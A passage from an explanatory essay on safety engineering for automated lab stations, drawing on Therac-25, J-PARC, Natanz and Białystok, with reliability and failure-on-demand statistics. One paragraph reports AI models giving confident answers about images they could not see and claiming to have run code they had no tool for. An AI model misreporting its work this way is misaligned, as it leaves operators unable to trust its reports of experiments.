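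The automatic trip could not have saved the target, because the supply took more than 6 milliseconds to shut down, longer than the pulse itself (Koseki and Naito, 2014, *Radioactive Material Leak at the Hadron Experimental Facility of J-PARC*). The alarms were still evidence that something had happened to the target, but the staff missed it because they explained each alarm separately. JAEA and KEK list restarting before finding the cause as one of the failures. They do not distinguish between exposure from the first pulse and exposure from the later running, so the harm done by the restart is unknown.

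The repairs shortened the shutdown time to less than a millisecond and reduced the supply's maximum current from 340 to 120 amperes, below the 159 amperes it reached in the accident. Koseki and Naito also write that an abnormal current deviation previously produced only a warning, but now stops the beam and shuts down the supply. This does not quite agree with the official table, which lists a tracking error from the supply among the signals that stopped the beam.

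### Commanded values in place of measured ones

The power supply fault at J-PARC was easy to diagnose afterwards because the control screen showed both the current the program requested and the current the supply delivered. Many control screens show only the requested value. At Tyler, the Therac-25's console showed only the electron mode the operator had typed.

On the Therac-25, the operator set the field size and the machine's angle by hand in the treatment room, then entered the same values at the console as part of the prescription. If the two sets of values matched, the screen showed "verified". Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before the first machine was installed, AECL changed the software to let them copy the values from the treatment room by pressing the return key. After that, a mistake made in the room could be copied into the prescription, and the screen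 would still show "verified".

The program also replaced any dose entered below a certain minimum with a figure from a stored "phantom table", without notifying the operator. The FDA knew of this by February 1987 and listed it among the features that could expose patients unnecessarily. Leveson and Turner do not connect it with any of the six overdoses.

In March 2005, St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan gave a man with tongue cancer radiation overdoses on three days, Walt Bogdanich reported in *The New York Times* in 2010. The accelerator shaped its beam with a multileaf collimator, a set of movable metal leaves that block radiation outside the tumour. The planning software crashed while a physicist was saving a revised plan, and the saved version lacked the instructions for the leaves. Unaware that the plan was incomplete, the staff treated him with the collimator wide open. The physicist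 discovered this in a test after the third treatment. A test of the saved plan before the first treatment could have revealed the error.

A designer could easily build the same confusion into the example station. When the orchestrator sends "heater off", the driver replies "OK" as soon as the heater's control box accepts the command, and the orchestrator records that the heater is off. If the box's relay has welded shut, the heater is still drawing 800 W, or about 3.5 A at 230 V. A current sensor in the supply cable would detect this. The screen should display "off requested" and "3.5 A measured" as separate items, and raise an alarm when they conflict for more than a second or two.

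### False readings inside the protective controller

Wrong sensor readings can also keep a separate protective controller from acting. Attackers deliberately caused this at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control system security, analysed the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). The plant had controllers that isolated failing centrifuges and released gas when the pressure rose too high. Malicious software on those controllers recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure build up. The legitimate protection program kept running, but both it and the control room received the recorded values.

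Natanz was sabotage by a capable attacker. A research laboratory is much more likely to suffer from an ordinary bug, but the result can be the same. Suppose the station has a second program, on its own computer, that is supposed to turn off the heater at 150 °C. If both programs get the temperature from the same driver, and that driver keeps returning an old value of 118 °C, the second program will not turn off the heater, and running it on a separate computer does not help.

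### Retries, suppressed errors and short logs

Laboratory software can continue after a fault without waiting for the operator to respond. When a driver cannot complete a command, it normally raises an exception, an error signal that stops the program unless other code handles it. Programmers often handle exceptions by trying the command again, since many faults in cables and networks disappear within a second. Retrying a sensor reading is usually harmless, but retrying a command that makes the equipment act may not be.

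Suppose the orchestrator sends the dosing pump a command to add 20 mL. The pump adds it, but its reply gets lost, so the orchestrator times out, treats the command as failed and sends it again. If the software allows three retries and only the last reply arrives, the reactor receives 80 mL, but the log may record one successful dose of 20 mL. Something similar happened at Hamilton, where each burst reached the patient but the console reported no dose.

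This mistake can be the default in general-purpose software. Temporal, a widely used program for running multi-step workflows, retries a failed step indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit. Its documentation advises developers to make steps idempotent, so that running a step twice has the same effect as running it once. The command "set the temperature to 120 °C" is already idempotent, but "add 20 mL" would have to become "bring the total delivered to 20 mL", and the pump would have to keep that count itself and retain it through a restart.

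Retries also hide equipment that is wearing out. Suppose a station reads its temperature every ten seconds through a loose connector that fails one time in ten. The driver makes up to four attempts per reading. If the failures are independent, all four attempts fail once in 10,000 readings, or a little less than once a day, while the first attempt fails 864 times a day. A log that records only final results shows about one error a day, so the technician has little reason to check the connector. Real connectors tend to fail in bursts, which would make the error count less regular, but the log would still understate the problem. Counting every failed attempt would show how often the connector fails and takes almost no extra work.

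Suppressing the exception is worse. A programmer who wants overnight runs to continue through brief interruptions may write code that returns the last good value whenever a reading fails. This produces the frozen 118 °C reading that keeps the example station's heater on, without an error message. The driver should instead return "no reading" when it fails to get a reading, and the control routine should turn off the heater after a few seconds without one.

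Detailed logs matter most after an accident. At J-PARC, the extraction specialist could work out what had happened from recorded currents and beam measurements. Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed audit trail, but the company said the computer did not have enough memory. Leveson and Turner point out that without such records, nobody can tell whether a sensor gave the wrong information, the program gave the wrong command, or the hardware briefly misbehaved. AECL lacked these records when it blamed a switch at Hamilton.

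An AI system that runs an experiment and then summarises it adds another layer that can hide a fault. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI describes testing its models on questions about scientific charts with the images removed. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5. Transluce, a research organisation, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so.

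Neither test involved a failed command to a laboratory instrument, and the large difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. The tests do show that a fluent account of a measurement is not evidence that anyone made it. The orchestrator should therefore attach the instruments' own records, including those of failed attempts, to any summary an AI system writes, and a person or program deciding whether to continue should use those records.

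### How many alarms to raise

Reporting every fault would not solve the problem. The Therac-25 stopped and displayed a message dozens of times on some days, and its operators learned to ignore the messages. At J-PARC, staff were used to certain alarms, which made an unfamiliar one easier to dismiss. If a laboratory woke its staff at night for each of those 864 failed readings, they would soon stop answering.

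The objection is correct about alarms but does not justify hiding faults. The driver can record a failed reading without alerting anyone, show a warning when the daily count of failures rises, and stop the heater after several seconds without a valid reading. J-PARC Center's *J-PARCハドロン実験施設における放射性物質漏えい事故について* (2013) proposed something similar for its radiation monitors, with alarms at several levels and extra screens so that shift crews at different facilities could see the same data.

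J-PARC also changed its procedure for alarms that nobody understands. Its old manual covered normal operation and emergencies but was vague about anything in between. The new rules add a middle state for events that leave staff unsure. Staff must stop the beam, gather the information, and restart only after confirming that every abnormal condition has gone, including any that the original fault caused. These steps are not required for a minor fault whose cause and effects are already known.

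How much a research facility is disrupted by stopping for every unexplained alarm depends on how often such alarms occur. The magnet supply at J-PARC had run without failure since 2009, and its tracking error was the first. For that signal, the rule would have caused one stop in about four years. A new instrument would cause many more in its first month, and its users will be tempted to relax the rule when they understand the equipment least.

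A useful fault report gives the person reading it enough information to choose between continuing and stopping. Suppose that the example station's temperature reading freezes at 118 °C with the heater at full power. The report should contain:

- the last valid measurement and its age: 118 °C, 95 seconds ago;
- the command and the measured response: heater commanded off, 3.5 A still flowing;
- the possible danger: the reactor may be at about 147 °C and rising towards its 150 °C limit;
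- the state of the protection: the separate cut-out has not tripped;
- the history: four failed readings in the past hour, none in the previous month;
- what to do: cut the heater's supply at the wall, and do not restart until a second thermometer confirms the temperature.

The estimate of 147 °C comes from the station's heating equation and assumes the reactor was at 120 °C when the readings stopped. It may be wrong, but the operator can see from it that the displayed 118 °C is no longer safe to trust. A comparable message at Tyler would have warned the operator that the dose reading was unreliable, that the patient might have received a severe overdose, and that the operator should go into the room before doing anything else.

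If the control program freezes, it stops updating the display, and the screen may keep showing the last values, all of them normal. The display therefore needs to show how old each value is, and it needs its own timer to blank the values when updates stop.

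## Why software looked reliable enough to replace interlocks

AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety before the accidents. In March 1983, a few months after the commercial version was ready, the company produced a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a hazard, such as an overdose, and works back to the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Once an engineer has assigned a probability to every event at the ends of the branches, the engineer can calculate the probability of the hazard, but the result depends on which events the tree includes.

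### The numbers in AECL's safety analyses

AECL's tree apparently left out programming errors. Leveson and Turner quote three assumptions from the final report:

- Extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis did not include any that remained.
- Programs do not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
- Computer errors come from faulty components, or from random disturbances such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

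The second assumption, that programs do not wear out, is true and probably explains much of the trust in software. But a program can still fail. The Therac-25's editing fault was in the code from the start and caused harm only when an operator typed quickly enough.

In the fault tree, AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", but justified neither number in its report. Leveson and Turner do not say whether these are probabilities per hour or per treatment. If the second is per treatment, the computer would select the wrong mode on average once in 250 million treatments. Eleven machines, each treating 40 patients a day for 250 days a year, would take about 2,300 years to give that many treatments, but at Tyler the beam and the turntable were in different modes twice in three weeks.

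After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that its changes had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) safer, even though its tests of the suspected switch were inconclusive. Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have multiplied the failure probability of a microswitch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. Even if that calculation was right, it did not account for the counter fault. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, AECL used the claimed improvement as evidence that its machine could not have caused the first Yakima burn.

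The safety analysis that followed the accidents did include software. *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in Leveson and Turner (1993), reports that AECL gave every software event the same "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. The sidebar compares this to using one failure rate for every type of failure in a car.

The figure was at least closer to the actual overdose rate. Nobody has published the machines' total running time, but if it was between 20,000 and 80,000 hours, the six overdoses amount to between 0.8 and 3 per 10,000 hours. The later analysis also assumed that if software started a dangerous event, no other part of the software would stop it. Leveson and Turner call this assumption reasonable and conservative. The accidents support it, because the program that set up the wrong beam also failed to detect it.

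### What failure-free hours can show

At a meeting of Therac-25 users, AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When users questioned him, he explained he meant "2,700 hours of use".

Suppose that software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A common convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives

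λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3/t

If no dangerous failure occurred in the Therac-25's 2,700 hours, the 95% upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is about 10⁻³ per hour, or one failure every 900 hours. A clinic that used its machine for 40 hours a week would reach 900 hours in about five months. The true rate may be much lower, but the clean record alone does not show this.

| Claimed failure rate, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time on one machine, running day and night |
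|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion | 34 million years |

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but even a thousand machines would need 340 years to support a rate of 10⁻⁹.

The calculation also assumes that the program stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly the count starts again after each change. The calculation further assumes that someone notices every failure. The Therac-25's console showed its worst overdoses as underdoses, so a tester without a separate dosimeter could have recorded an overdose as a harmless pause.

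Above all, the test must resemble later use. Thousands of hours of slow typing provide almost no evidence about what happens when somebody types fast. Ed Miller of the FDA made this point in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without accident, but he thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. He concluded that the design must keep such errors from having catastrophic results.

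This assumption is especially weak in a research laboratory. The example station might run one recipe for 3,000 hours without trouble, then receive a new recipe, a new driver and a different pump in the same week. Those hours still provide some evidence about the heater's firmware, but very little about how the new parts work together.

### Two general arguments from 1993

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates how long a program that has run without failure will continue to do so. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 2,700 failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another 2,700 hours, but its chance of survival is 95% only for the next 142 hours, or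 about six days.

An observer may have good reasons to expect a new machine to be safe, such as the manufacturer's record of building safe ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If AECL's two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, count as successes, this formula gives the Therac-25 a three in four chance of being safe. Even that estimate is too high, because the Therac-20's hardware had hidden the editing fault.

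Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

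Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion for aircraft. They considered a common target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

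Butler and Finelli also examine whether designers could avoid the long test by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million test inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so agreement between versions is weaker evidence that they are correct than it appears.

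Neither argument shows that software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that US telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. They claim that nobody can demonstrate such reliability before the software has been in use for a long time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

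Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that are quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target, while one that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years. They consider the exception of little use for aircraft, where the computers work fast and checking each answer takes time.

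The exception is much more useful for protection. The example station's heater should need its cut-out very rarely, and a test is easy to check because the output should switch off. Engineers rate such a function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed. By the same statistics, n simulated demands without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A test rig that sent the cut-out's program a false overheating signal every ten seconds could run 3,000 tests in a little over eight hours and, if none failed, support a bound of about 10⁻³.

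The result is valid only if the simulated signals vary as real ones would, with fast and slow rises, noise, and readings that disappear halfway. The test covers only the program, so the sensor and contactor need separate tests. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance of the time never allowed claims of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

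### The Białystok accident

Hardware interlocks also have weaknesses. Their parts wear out and stick, and a technician who bypasses one during set-up may forget to restore it.

On 27 February 2001, five breast cancer patients at the Białystok Oncology Centre in Poland received severe overdoses from an accelerator whose interlock had failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts to investigate and published *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004), which traces the accident to two electronic faults. The accelerator was a Neptun 10P, a Polish version of the French Neptune. AECL's Therac-6 was also a version of a French Neptune, so the two machines probably came from the same design.

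Two ion chambers, powered through the same fuse, measured the beam. A control circuit compared their signal with the selected dose rate and adjusted the electron gun's current. When the fuse failed, apparently around the time of a power cut, the chambers stopped working properly. The circuit responded as if the beam were too weak and raised the current to its upper limit.

An interlock should have prevented the restart. The start-up sequence tested the dose monitors, and if they had failed, a signal was supposed to travel through a diode to the interlock and block the beam. But the diode was broken, so the signal never arrived and the panel showed a green light.

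The display showed about 100 monitor units a minute instead of nearly 300. The physicist, who had restarted the machine and checked its controls, lengthened the backup timer from 1.3 to 1.5 minutes so the treatment could finish. Later that day, the hospital's physicists measured an output about 37 times normal for that beam. The prescribed doses were 2 to 2.5 grays (200 to 250 rads), and tests on rib samples from three patients indicated doses as high as 60 to 80 grays. All five patients needed surgery.

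The Białystok accident shows that hardware can fail silently and that adding an interlock does not guarantee protection, but it does not show that software would have been safer. The interlock was not fail-safe, unlike the X-ray cabinet's wire loop. It needed a signal to work, so when a part broke, the interlock could no longer stop the beam.

The diode fault was also easy to find, because disconnecting the chambers' supply and checking whether the machine still started would have revealed it every time. The IAEA recommends testing such interlocks before each new treatment. This machine treated about 40 patients a day, so with that schedule a hidden fault would have lasted only minutes. Under the six-monthly tests that the DOE guide advises for X-ray machines, it could last for months. Running the test automatically would be a good use of software in protection. No test this simple would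 have revealed the Therac-25's editing fault.

### Proving a program correct

Formal verification can cover inputs that testing misses. An engineer writes down exactly what the program must do and proves mathematically that it does so for every input, including rare combinations.

A computer can check every case of a very small program. Suppose the example station's cut-out runs a program with three inputs: a temperature reading with 4,096 possible values, a reset button, and one stored bit that records whether the cut-out has tripped. An ordinary computer can check all 4,096 × 2 × 2 = 16,384 combinations in well under a second. The check would confirm, for example, that no combination with a reading above 150 °C leaves the heater on.

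Checking every case would also have found the Therac-25's counter fault, which depended on a single byte, if somebody had known what to check. The whole control program was far too large for this method. A hundred one-byte variables have about 10²⁴⁰ combinations, before counting the different orders in which tasks can read and change them. Engineers can prove properties of large programs without listing every case, but the work grows quickly with the program's size and the number of tasks that share data.

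Littlewood and Strigini object to relying on proofs, first because a proof can contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem, and verification tools have improved since 1993. Their second objection, which still applies, is that a proof is about a description of the system, and the description may be wrong. The cut-out's program could be proved correct and still leave the heater on because its temperature probe had slipped out of the liquid. A proof that the Therac-25's program responded correctly to its dose readings would not have helped when the ion chambers saturated.

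Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no problem where this was possible. A temperature cut-out is about as small and well understood as a safety problem can be. Verification therefore strengthens the case for putting a simple safety function in its own small program, but it helps much less when the check is part of an orchestrator that changes every week.

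### Why small protection is easier to justify

The arguments about testing and proof concern complexity, so they apply to circuits as well as programs. A panel of 200 relays could easily be harder to check than a program of 50 lines. Littlewood and Strigini say that building a complex function in hardware usually doesn't help, because a complicated circuit can have as many design faults as the program it replaces. They give the mechanical thermostat as an exception, since it uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and is much simpler than a thermostat that runs software.

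AECL's final safety analysis made a similar distinction. Its consultant found the code for beam shutoff, symmetry control and dose calibration straightforward, and AECL added no further hardware interlocks for those functions. It did add them for scanning and energy selection, where the code was more complex. Leveson and Turner doubt that any of the code was straightforward, because every function ran in the same multitasking program and shared its variables. Even a simple routine is not easy to check if other code can change its data or stop it from running.

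For the example station, this favours a separate cut-out with one sensor, one limit and one output. It could be a mechanical thermostat or a small program on its own controller. An engineer can list the ways either could fail and test each one in an afternoon, then repeat the tests every few months. Nobody can do this for the orchestrator, drivers and firmware together. With the cut-out in place, the laboratory does not need to show that its control software almost never overheats the reactor, which would take years of failure-free running on an unchanged station.

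## What makes a safety function independent

A cut-out with its own box and contactor can still depend on the control software, like the X-ray cabinet whose door switch acts only through the computer. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, and Leveson made the same observation in 2017. Leveson and Turner recommend treating all of a machine's software as one component and designing the machine so that no single software error can be catastrophic.

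A single shared part removes a safety function's independence, so an engineer has to check six things separately: the sensor, the logic, the final element, the power supply, the communication links, and the authority to change settings.

### Where sharing hides

Suppose the example station's cut-out has its own thermocouple, but the lid has only one free port, so the builder pushed both thermocouples into the same metal pocket. If the pocket slips out of the liquid, both readings fall, and the controller adds heat while the cut-out's reading stays below its limit. Separate ports prevent this but leave other common causes of failure. A sticky product that coats one probe will also coat the other, and both will respond late. If a technician calibrates both against a reference thermometer that reads low, both will read low.

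The logic is shared whenever the safety check runs on the processor that creates the hazard. For example, a robot arm's door switch is often wired to a spare input on the robot's own controller. If that controller freezes with the motors running, the door check freezes too. Adding a backup controller does not solve the problem. IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for safety functions built from instruments, does not count a "hot backup" controller as independent of the primary, according to a 2025 podcast by Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, sits on the US committee that works on the standard. The two controllers share parts and firmware, and the backup takes over only after something has detected that the primary has failed.

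An over-temperature cut-out needs its own final element, even though the heater already has a relay that can turn it off. If the controller holds 120 °C by closing that relay every ten seconds, the relay operates about three million times a year, and its contacts may eventually weld. The heater then stays on and overheats the reactor, and a cut-out that works through the same relay can't stop it. A separate contactor that moves only for tests and trips wears far more slowly.

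A shared power supply is usually harmless when loss of power causes the trip, but dangerous when the safe state needs power. For example, if a station running a heat-producing reaction has its normal and emergency cooling pumps on the same circuit, one tripped breaker disables both. A shared supply can also deliver too much voltage. If a 24-volt supply rises to 40 volts, it may destroy both the controller and the cut-out's electronics.

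A safety function can lose its independence by sharing a communication path with the control system. For example, a solvent vapour detector might send its alarm through the same network switch that carries the orchestrator's commands. If the switch locks up, the dosing pump continues with its last command, and neither the orchestrator nor the detector's alarm can stop it. A direct wire from the detector to the pump's contactor would avoid this. Alternatively, the detector could send a signal continually, and the pump could stop whenever that signal is lost.

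Shared authority to change settings is the easiest dependence to miss, because the hardware may be entirely separate. Suppose the cut-out accepts a new limit over a data cable, and the driver sets that limit 30 °C above whatever temperature the recipe requests. If somebody types 210 instead of 120, the driver sets the controller to 210 °C and raises the cut-out's limit to 240 °C, on a reactor that must not exceed 150 °C. The first edition of IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2003) addresses this kind of fault by requiring that programming access to ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. On the station, staff could set the limit with a dial on the cut-out and leave the cable unplugged.

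A bypass is also a setting. Kenexis warns that a single switch that bypasses several devices can leave all of them disabled if somebody forgets to restore it. Leveson was surprised by how many newer safety-critical systems had unsafe interface features, such as letting operators turn off alarms without showing that they were off. The next person to use the equipment would assume the alarms still worked.

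Most of these faults are easy to create on purpose. An engineer can fill the reactor with water, lower the cut-out's limit to 60 °C, and start heating. The engineer then pulls out the controller's probe, freezes the program, and unplugs the network, one at a time. If the heater still stops at 60 °C every time, the cut-out does not depend on any of them. This test would not reveal a shared calibration error, so someone also has to compare the cut-out's reading with a trusted thermometer.

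Complete separation is not always necessary. The IEC allows the two systems to exchange operating information if this cannot compromise the safety function, so the cut-out can report its temperature to the computer. The IEC restricts sharing a device when the device's failure would cause a demand on the safety function, but even then it permits sharing if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Engineers can estimate that risk with a few simple formulas.

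### How often a single trip fails

A trip can fail without anybody noticing until the next demand or the next proof test, a periodic test that reveals hidden failures. Let λ be the rate of dangerous hidden failures, in failures per year, and T the time between proof tests, in years. The probability of failure on demand, PFD, for a trip with one channel is then about

PFD ≈ λT/2

Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026) derives this from the chance that the trip has failed by time t after a test, which is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small, this is close to λt, so the chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and averages λT/2. The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, tests find every failure, repairs make the trip as good as new, and λT is below about 0.1.

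If D is the number of demands per year, the accident rate is about

accidents per year ≈ D × PFD

This works only when demands on the safety function are rare, which Lundteigen defines as no more than one a year. For more frequent demands, engineers use the hourly rate of dangerous failures instead.

Suppose that the example station's reactor would overheat once in five years without a trip, so D is 0.2 a year. Suppose also that λ is 0.02 a year and that staff test the trip yearly. The PFD is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, and the accident rate is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years. A laboratory with twenty such stations should expect one accident in 25 years. These values are illustrative, but the size of λ is realistic. It equals about 2.3 failures per million hours, and Lundteigen's worked example uses 1 per million hours for a sensor and 3 for a valve.

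Testing matters as much as the quality of the parts. Monthly tests would cut the PFD to about 0.0008, and ten years without a test would raise it to about 0.09. Tests can also miss failures. For example, a "test" button on the cut-out might open the contactor without checking whether the probe is in the liquid. Lundteigen gives 85% to 95% as an example of the share of dangerous failures that a test finds. If the yearly test finds 90%, and the rest stay hidden until somebody replaces the trip after ten years, the PFD is 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019, almost double what it would be if the test found every dangerous failure.

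### The cost of a shared thermometer

Now suppose that the trip has no thermometer of its own and uses the controller's. Thermometer faults cause 40% of the demands, because a low reading makes the controller add heat. The trip fails in every one of those cases, since it gets the same low reading. In the other 60% it fails one time in 100, as before. The accident rate becomes

0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08 a year

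or one accident in about 12 years. Saving one probe has made accidents 40 times as frequent.

Improving the rest of the trip hardly lowers the accident rate. The rate is still 0.08 with monthly tests, and it would be 0.08 even with a contactor and logic that never failed. If thermometer faults caused only 1% of demands, sharing the thermometer would still double the accident rate.

In these figures, the controller's thermometer is poor and has a dangerous fault every twelve or thirteen years, perhaps because staff pull it out whenever they clean the vessel. The independent trip's λ of 0.02 is for a better probe, fixed in place. But even if the trip's own probe were as bad as the controller's, λ would rise only to about 0.1 and the PFD to 0.05. Provided that the two probes do not fail together, the accident rate would then be about 0.01 a year, eight times lower than with a shared probe.

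The ordinary PFD calculation adds up the failure rates of the trip's parts, so it gives the same result whether or not the controller also uses the thermometer. The IEC notes that when a shared device fails, it immediately creates a demand to which the safety function may be unable to respond. The formula averages over the time a failure stays hidden between tests, which is irrelevant when the failure itself creates the demand.

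### How much credit an ordinary control system gets

A safety function that fails on one demand in 100 reduces accidents a hundredfold, so it has a risk reduction factor of 100. IEC 61511 limits the factor engineers can claim for an ordinary control system, meaning one not designed to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The 2003 edition set the limit at "below 10", and according to Kenexis, the 2016 edition also allows exactly 10. A soft limit in such a system therefore counts as failing on at least one demand in ten, however well it has worked so far.

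If the station's only protection were a soft limit with full credit, its accident rate would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year. But the soft limit gets this credit only for demands that don't also disable it. According to a note in the standard, the control system may itself have caused the demand. Kenexis concludes that engineers probably shouldn't count a control loop as protection when its own failure caused the demand. On the station, a soft limit that uses the controller's thermometer should get no credit for protecting against a fault in that thermometer.

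The 2016 edition also limits how many protective functions in one control system may count in the analysis of a single accident. The limit is one if the control system causes the demand and two if something else does. Suppose the temperature controller sticks at full power, and the same control system contains both a soft limit and an alarm that calls a technician. The laboratory may claim a factor of 10 for one of them, but not 100 for both. Where two functions do count, Kenexis advises giving them separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final elements, so that they share only the processor. Kenexis calculates that such a pair can reach a combined factor of 100, but that the shared processor prevents it from reaching 1,000.

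Under a further rule, which Kenexis calls probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard, nobody may claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Together, the two limits mean that if a control system can cause an accident and only another function of the same system protects against it, the lowest accident rate anybody can claim is about one in 110 years.

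The limit of 10 is a round number that Kenexis traces to the risk analysis procedures of the early 1990s, not to measurements, and some control systems surely do better. It still fits the evidence about testing, since a laboratory that changes its software every month will rarely run long enough without a failure to justify a better figure. A company can claim more only if it designs the control system to the requirements of the standard.

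### Adding a second channel

A trip can have two channels, each with its own sensor, logic and contactor, either of which can stop the heater. If the channels failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t would be about (λt)², and its average over the test interval would be (λT)²/3. In practice, some failures affect both channels from one cause. If β is the share of a channel's failures that do so, the PFD is about

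PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives the same result in a different form. Lundteigen also reduces the first term slightly to avoid counting the common failures twice.

For the station, with β = 0.1, the first term is 0.02²/3 ≈ 0.00013 and the second is 0.1 × 0.02/2 = 0.001, so common causes account for almost nine-tenths of the total. The table compares the arrangements, with 0.2 demands a year for each.

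| Protection against overheating | PFD | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Trip that shares the controller's thermometer | 0.41 | 0.08 | 12 years |
| Soft limit with its own thermometer and full credit | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| One independent trip | 0.01 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 4,400 years |
| Two channels, no common causes | 0.00013 | 0.00003 | 37,500 years |

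When channels can fail from a common cause, adding more than two barely lowers the PFD. Lundteigen compares systems with one to four channels, with β at 5%. The second channel reduces the PFD from 0.0044 to 0.00024, the third reduces it to 0.00022, and the fourth makes no visible difference. Without common causes, four channels would have a PFD of about one in a billion.

The value of β is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1% to 10%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives higher values, based on about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It suggests 15% for temperature, pressure, level and flow sensors, where the industry's data handbook had 6%, and 11% to 20% for the other equipment. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no common-cause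 failures and others had very many, so an average is a poor guide to a particular site. There is no obvious reason to assume a lower value in a laboratory than on an oil platform when two identical probes sit in the same small vessel and the same person installed and calibrated both.

Designers can reduce β by making the channels different. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist from a machinery standard, IEC 62061, that assigns points to such measures and converts the total into a value of β between 10% and 1%. Sensing by two different physical principles earns 10 points, and separate cables and separate enclosures earn 5 each. On the station, a thermocouple in one channel and a mechanical thermostat in the other would earn the 10 points. The points are judgements, but they show which measures are likely to help.

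β describes failures common to the trip's two channels, so a low β does not show that the trip is independent of the controller. If every channel took its temperature reading from the controller's thermometer, the accident rate would stay near 0.08 a year however many channels the trip had.

Leveson objects to using such probabilities for any system that contains software. She reports that in every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic assessment to convince managers that the accident could not happen. As an alternative, she cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence verifiable by observation, measurement or test. The navy lost a submarine every three years on average before it created the programme in 1963, and lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the next 54 years. The programme changed far more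 than the use of probabilities, so its record does not show that leaving them out prevented losses.

Her objection does apply to the last rows of the table. The station's λ covers worn contacts and broken wires, but not a wrongly set limit or an unforeseen hazard. Over thousands of years, such mistakes would probably cause more accidents than worn parts, so nobody should promise a laboratory 4,400 safe years. The figure of 0.08 accidents a year for a shared thermometer depends on how often the thermometer fails. It barely depends on λ, because nearly all of those accidents come from demands that the trip cannot respond to.

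### Can separately written programs fail independently?

If both channels run the same program, a fault in it disables both. Butler and Finelli examined the remedy of writing a separate program for each channel, which gives its full benefit only if the programs fail independently. In the 1980s, many engineers assumed they would, and some had already used pairs of such programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

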